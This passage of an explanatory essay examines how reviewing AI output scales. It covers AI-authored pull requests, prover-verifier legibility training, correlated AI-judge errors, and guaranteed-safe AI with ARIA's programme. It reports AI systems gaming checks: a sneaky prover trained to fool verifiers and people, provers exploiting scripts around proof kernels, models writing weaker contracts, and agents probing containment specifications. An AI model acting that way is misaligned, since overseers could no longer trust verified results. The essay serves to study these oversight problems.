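The human effort needed to review a proof therefore depends mostly on how many unfamiliar definitions the theorem's statement uses. Much of that effort is needed only once, because later theorems can reuse definitions that experts have already checked.

### Twice as many code changes

Code reviewers rarely have a complete specification to read instead of the program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

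Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
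| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total grew by a factor of 3.1, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests got no human review. Among those that people did review, AI-written pull requests spent about 20% more time between the first human review and merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

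The share of pull requests that *reverted* (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they warn that a revert rate misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. It has other weaknesses as a measure of unintended solutions:

- Somebody has to notice the fault before anyone can revert the change. With less human review, people may notice fewer faults.
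- Developers often fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.
- Growth dilutes the rate. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, always three months later, and the number of changes grows by 10% a month. Reverts will then make up only 1.5% of each month's changes.

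He et al. checked whether developers who submitted an AI-written change were more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository, and found no difference within two weeks. The comparison leaves out bugs that other developers fixed and bugs that took longer to appear.

The flat revert rate is therefore weak evidence that review takes little effort even when solutions are long and hard to read. The company kept its review costs down largely by having people review less, and nobody measured how many wrong changes got through. Outside developers could estimate that number by reading a random sample of changes merged before and after the order.

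### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also try to make each solution easier to review. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use the term *legibility* for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. They found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems can make its solutions less legible. To counter this, they trained three kinds of model over several rounds:

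1. A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A *helpful prover* learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A *sneaky prover* learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

Over the training rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then had people check solutions in limited time. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

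The first of these results supports the view that review can stay easy, since a small model stood in for human reviewers during training and the reviewers' job became easier. The second supports the view that review takes more effort as solutions grow longer and harder to read, because a model trained against a weak checker also got better at fooling people. Ordinary training against a faulty checker resembles a mixture of the helpful and sneaky provers' training.

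Training the helpful prover to be legible left it less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from solutions labeled as right or wrong.

One way to avoid the loss of accuracy is to have one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Sernau's team likewise rewrote a finished solution when it shortened the Riemann proof, which took a few days. Jay reports that the team released two editions, a compact one and a readable one with extensive documentation and about 300,000 lines of code. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so length alone is a poor guide to how hard a solution is to review.

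Rewriting a proof is safe in Lean because comparator can confirm that the new proof establishes the same theorem. But a rewritten program that passes the same incomplete tests may behave differently from the original in cases the tests don't cover. The reviewer would then be reading a clear program that isn't equivalent to the one in use.

### AI reviewers and their blind spots

AI reviewers can read long work quickly. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, someone else posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems in it within hours.

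A second reading adds little if the reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes that the author makes. This matters at a company where AI writes about 90% of the pull requests and reviews 84% of them. Using several AI reviewers may not help much either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

Adding judges can even make accepted answers less likely to be correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. A third of the wrong answers are deceptive, and each judge accepts those 70% of the time. Judges always reject the other wrong answers. An answer accepted by one judge is then correct 79% of the time. A large panel that votes by majority accepts nearly every correct answer but also nearly every deceptive one, so its accepted answers are correct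 only 75% of the time. Iyengar proves that this decline happens whenever voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real AI judges met that condition on the competition problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

A panel could require unanimity instead. In the invented example, answers that eight judges all accept are correct 96% of the time, but the panel rejects 57% of the correct answers. People would then have to review those or do without them.

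Reviews of scientific papers show a similar overlap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey taken after an AI conference tried out AI reviews. In that survey, 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

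Some blind spots come from how people use a model rather than from the model itself. Liu describes a number theory paper that three frontier systems reviewed for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them, then used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that the newer GPT-6 Astra had missed. With GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI papers. Liu, who presents OSVerify as one of the group's own systems, selected these cases, so they don't show how often it succeeds.

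Using both human and AI reviewers avoids much of the overlap. In the study of Nature-family papers, a human and an AI reviewer made the same criticism only 5.1% of the time, and 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. A panel therefore loses little variety if an AI replaces one human, but a lot if AIs replace them all.

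## What does each view predict for guaranteed-safe AI?

Guaranteed-safe AI would apply the kind of review used for machine-checked proofs to AI systems that act in the world. A verifier would check the system, and people would check the formal definition of safety and the model of the world that the proof relies on. A mistake in either could let a dangerous system through with a valid proof.

### The three components

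In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues build the guarantee from three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally it produces a *proof certificate*, which anyone can check. A weaker guarantee might only limit the probability of a violation.

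One of their examples is a self-driving car, which a much simplified version can illustrate. The specification is that the car must never run into a stationary obstacle. The world model assumes that full braking reduces the car's speed by at least 8 metres per second every second, so a car moving at v metres per second stops within v²/16 metres. If d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, the certificate is the condition

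d ≥ v²/16

The verifier has to establish three things:

1. The condition holds when the journey starts.
2. The controller always brakes fully before the condition can fail. (Full braking then keeps it true.)
3. The condition rules out a collision. If d reaches 0, then v² can't be more than 0, so the car has stopped.

Together these cover every journey the world model allows. The controller may be a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier can establish the second point.

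Now suppose the road is wet and full braking reduces the speed by only 4 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the certificate allows the car to start braking as late as 25 metres from the obstacle, but the car now needs 50 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second even though the proof is still valid, because the braking rate in the world model was too high.

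The specification also has gaps. A car that never moves satisfies it, and so does one that always brakes as late and as hard as possible, even if this injures its passengers.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps, a system proved safe for those steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. They suggest that operators could let a system run for a limited time and then shut it down safely unless the verifier approves it again.

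### Wrong or incomplete specifications

Engineers already write formal safety specifications for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. An engineer can substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to such substitutes.

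Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI discuss several ways to get a better specification. One is to learn it from data about what people want, though the data usually fit many different specifications. Another is to use a *conservative* specification, which demands more than safety strictly requires so that small mistakes in it do no harm. Engineers can also specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to define. AI systems could help by criticising a proposed specification or finding cases where two candidates disagree.

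They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. This removes one source of pressure to exploit the specification, but a system that also has to be fast or cheap will still favour the fastest or cheapest acceptable plan.

They would let regulators and the public audit the specification and challenge the assumptions behind it. Once a system is running, a monitor would check for signs that the world model is wrong. In the car example, the monitor could compare the car's actual braking with the assumed 8 metres per second every second, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two didn't match.

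### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to put some of this into practice through its £59m *Safeguarded AI* programme. Nora Ammann directs the programme, and Dalrymple, its first director, is now an adviser.

The original plan was to build a *gatekeeper* that would release an AI system's output only after verifying it, and to demonstrate this in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only in this way. The plan has since changed a good deal. In the revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

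In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18m machine-learning project. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the abilities the project was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on cybersecurity and on tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.

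Eight cybersecurity projects share £22m under ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make formal verification practical on a large scale. According to the call, formal verification has been rare because it takes so much labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

The call also acknowledges that a verified system can fail because its specification is incomplete, because its designers overlooked a kind of attack, or because the software and hardware beneath it don't behave as assumed. It therefore divides the work into eight-week cycles:

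1. For six weeks, each team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification.
2. For one week, an independent *red team* tries to break the component.
3. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and choose their next target.

These cycles come close to testing both views, but the results are harder to interpret because the targets change. If the red team finds fewer flaws in the fifth cycle than in the first, the specifications may have improved, or the builders may have chosen an easier component. Having the red team retest old components with newer AI models would help separate these explanations.

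The call planned £2m to £3m for one red team that would test three to five systems at once, and £2.5m to £3.5m for each team of builders. If it tested four systems, the red team would have about a fifth as much money per system as the builders. A component that survives this testing has withstood a fairly small attack compared with what real attackers might attempt over several years.

ARIA also expected AI-driven search to find flaws in proof checkers. About two months after the call, the Collatz "disproof" exposed one in Lean. Lean's developers quickly fixed it, so the episode partly supports each view.

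Other researchers are working on the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent keep learning a predictive model while it acts, and build a simpler symbolic version of that model for the verifier. Engineers could then measure how far the two models differ, and detect and correct departures from the specification.

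### What the two views predict

On the growth view, a specification's success against one system is weak evidence that it will hold up against the next. Suppose engineers simulate 3,000 of a system's approved plans and none causes harm. They can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its approved plans is harmful. But that bound applies only to that system, and only if users choose plans the same way as in the tests. If one plan in 2,000 is harmful, 3,000 tests will miss the problem 22% of the time. If those harmful plans are also the cheapest, and users start asking for the cheapest of 1,000 approved plans, they will get a harmful one 39% of the time.

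The formula (1 − ε)^n has the same problem. An engineer might estimate ε from ordinary behaviour, but a strong planner may favour plans that look good because the world model is wrong about them.

The growth view also predicts that failures will be most common when a safe solution is hard to find. Suppose a grid operator asks for a schedule that keeps every building supplied during a storm, and no safe schedule exists. A weak system will probably find nothing that the verifier accepts, so the backup system takes over. A stronger system may find a schedule that the verifier accepts but that overloads a transformer in a way the specification doesn't cover. Engineers could test for this as ImpossibleBench does for coding agents, by setting goals that no safe plan can achieve and counting how often the verifier still accepts a plan.

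If the growth view is right, developers also need to run adversarial tests that search for gaps in the specification, using a system at least as capable as the one they intend to deploy and giving it as many attempts as the deployed system will have. They would have to repeat these tests for every new model.

On the view that review takes few resources, most failures appear in simulation, where they do no damage. Each repair to the specification then protects every later system that uses it, so the remaining failure rate falls each round even as the systems get stronger.

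Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the effort guaranteed-safe AI requires would be spread over time. They expect that checking each new system will take much less work once people have good specifications and scalable verification. This relies on something like the assumption that a good specification will still work for new systems. If every new system requires a fresh search for gaps in the old specification, much of the reduction in work disappears.

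| Observation | Growth view | Cheap-review view |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger system faces a specification that held up against a weaker one | Many new failures | Few new failures |
| Tasks on which failures occur | Mostly those where a safe plan is hard to find | Mostly those covered by new, little-tested specifications |
| A stronger system faces a repaired specification | It finds a way around the repair | The repair holds |
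| Failure rate over rounds, with a stronger system each time | Level or rising | Falling |
| Where people first see most failures | In use | In simulation |

The fourth row can distinguish the two views only if the system gets stronger between rounds. If the system stays the same, both views predict a falling rate, because each repair removes some of the gaps that system can find.

### How far the record on programs and proofs carries over

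A theorem statement is usually short, and a failed proof wastes only computing time. If a prover exploits a mistake in the statement, somebody corrects it and runs the prover again, so a Lean benchmark can be improved by learning from repeated failures. A safety specification for a chemical plant has to cover far more, and a failure may kill people before anyone can correct the specification. Learning from repeated failures is therefore not an acceptable way to improve the specification for such a plant, or for a system that could start an epidemic.

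Unlike pure mathematics, guaranteed-safe AI also depends on a world model, and a simulation built on the same world model as the proof can't reveal that model's mistakes. In the car example, a simulator that assumes dry-road braking will never show the crash on the wet road. The cheap-review view's main safeguard therefore works much better for gaps in the specification than for errors in the world model. Finding those errors takes independent evidence, such as tests on a real wet road. Similarly, the bugs that researchers found in the verified distributed systems all lay outside the verified protocols.

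An AI system can also change the world that its model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate earlier safety tests. A system might even make an assumption false because doing so is useful, as synthesized robot controllers have done. Engineers have a general remedy for some of those controllers, but it requires a formal model of what the environment can still do.

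Dalrymple argues in ARIA's interview that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI system to exploit than tests are, because a proof must cover every case. The evidence mostly supports this for the kernel itself. But stronger verification shifts exploitation to whatever people haven't verified. AI provers have exploited the scripts around the kernel, and models trained to write contracts have learned to write weaker ones.

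However, a safety specification can err on the side of caution, whereas a theorem statement has to mean exactly what its author intended. If the car's world model assumes braking of only 4 metres per second every second, the certificate becomes d ≥ v²/8 and the car is safe on both dry and wet roads. At 20 metres per second, it must start braking 50 metres from an obstacle instead of 25. Allowing for ice, with braking of 1 metre per second every second, would raise this to 200 metres. Adding more caution eventually makes the car too slow to be worth using, which gives its owner a reason to relax the specification.

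Designers can also restrict what the system may do. In program repair, larger search spaces contained many more wrong patches that passed the tests, so a smaller space should leave fewer ways to exploit the specification. If an AI system may only choose among 50 electricity schedules, engineers can examine all 50 in advance. This excludes any better schedule that isn't on the list, but that may be worth it for a power grid.

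### The argument over the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Formal verification ruled out certain faults in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

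Martinez Suñe replied that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification may set a limit on the probability of harm. That describes the proposal fairly, but Dickson's post already points out that a DNA synthesis machine with a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less attractive than one that provably can't make it. A proved limit could be far below 1%, but it depends on the world model being accurate. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something critical, a proved limit of one in a billion supports a real limit of only about 1%.

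DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Dickson argues that a verifier would need to simulate a new virus and a human body over several years to predict whether the virus would harm people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

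*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains both a narrow and a broad version of the proposal, although a commenter on Dickson's post objects that the actual proposal was narrower than Dickson suggests. The narrow version is a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. The broad version is an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. Dickson's objection applies to the broad version because it requires a model of how molecules cause disease. The narrow version avoids that objection, but the growth view is a bigger problem for it, because a list of known pathogens doesn't include ones that a stronger system might design.

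Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model, and they give three replies:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

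The second reply is the weakest. A dangerous system only needs to predict what its own plan will do, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit. The third reply is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them.

Human behaviour is particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asks how anyone could do this for human psychology. If the model allows every conceivable reaction to a message, it includes harmful ones, so the verifier has to reject every message. If it leaves some reactions out, a manipulative system could exploit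 them.

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help much with modelling and specification before superintelligence, by which point it would be too late. The prediction about proofs has held up well. Levent Alpöge has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean community certified the proof. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude has also proved that a Lean checker's algorithm is sound. This record contains no comparable success in modelling the physical world. Ammann expects that as proving scales up, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

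Max Tegmark, a strong advocate of provable safety, describes a different route in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. The example shows that a proof can replace trust in a black box, but it doesn't help with defining harm, because addition has an exact specification that everyone accepts. Tegmark also argues that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

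Dickson's last objection is that even with a perfect proof that a DNA synthesis machine is safe, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. It could have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering. Inspectors would still need to check these parts, but the parts would be simpler. Dickson expects physical systems to require intensive and continuous inspection.

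The two sides are closest on software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A commenter on the defence of guaranteed-safe AI, who thinks much of the agenda doesn't work yet, also considers software security worth pursuing. The behaviour of code is easier to describe completely than that of a cell or a crowd. ARIA accordingly limits its claim to attacks that work by sending data to a computer, which it estimates account for 30 to 40% of cyberattack costs. The claim excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, misconfigured systems or tampered supplies, so even perfect proofs would leave more than half of the damage.

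Proving that a program resists attack is also easier than proving that it does no harm, because the second proof needs a description of everything the program could affect, not just a specification of the program itself. ARIA's projects range from protecting the code on Android devices to containing AI agents. Containment tests the growth view more directly, because the agent can itself search for gaps in the specification meant to contain it.
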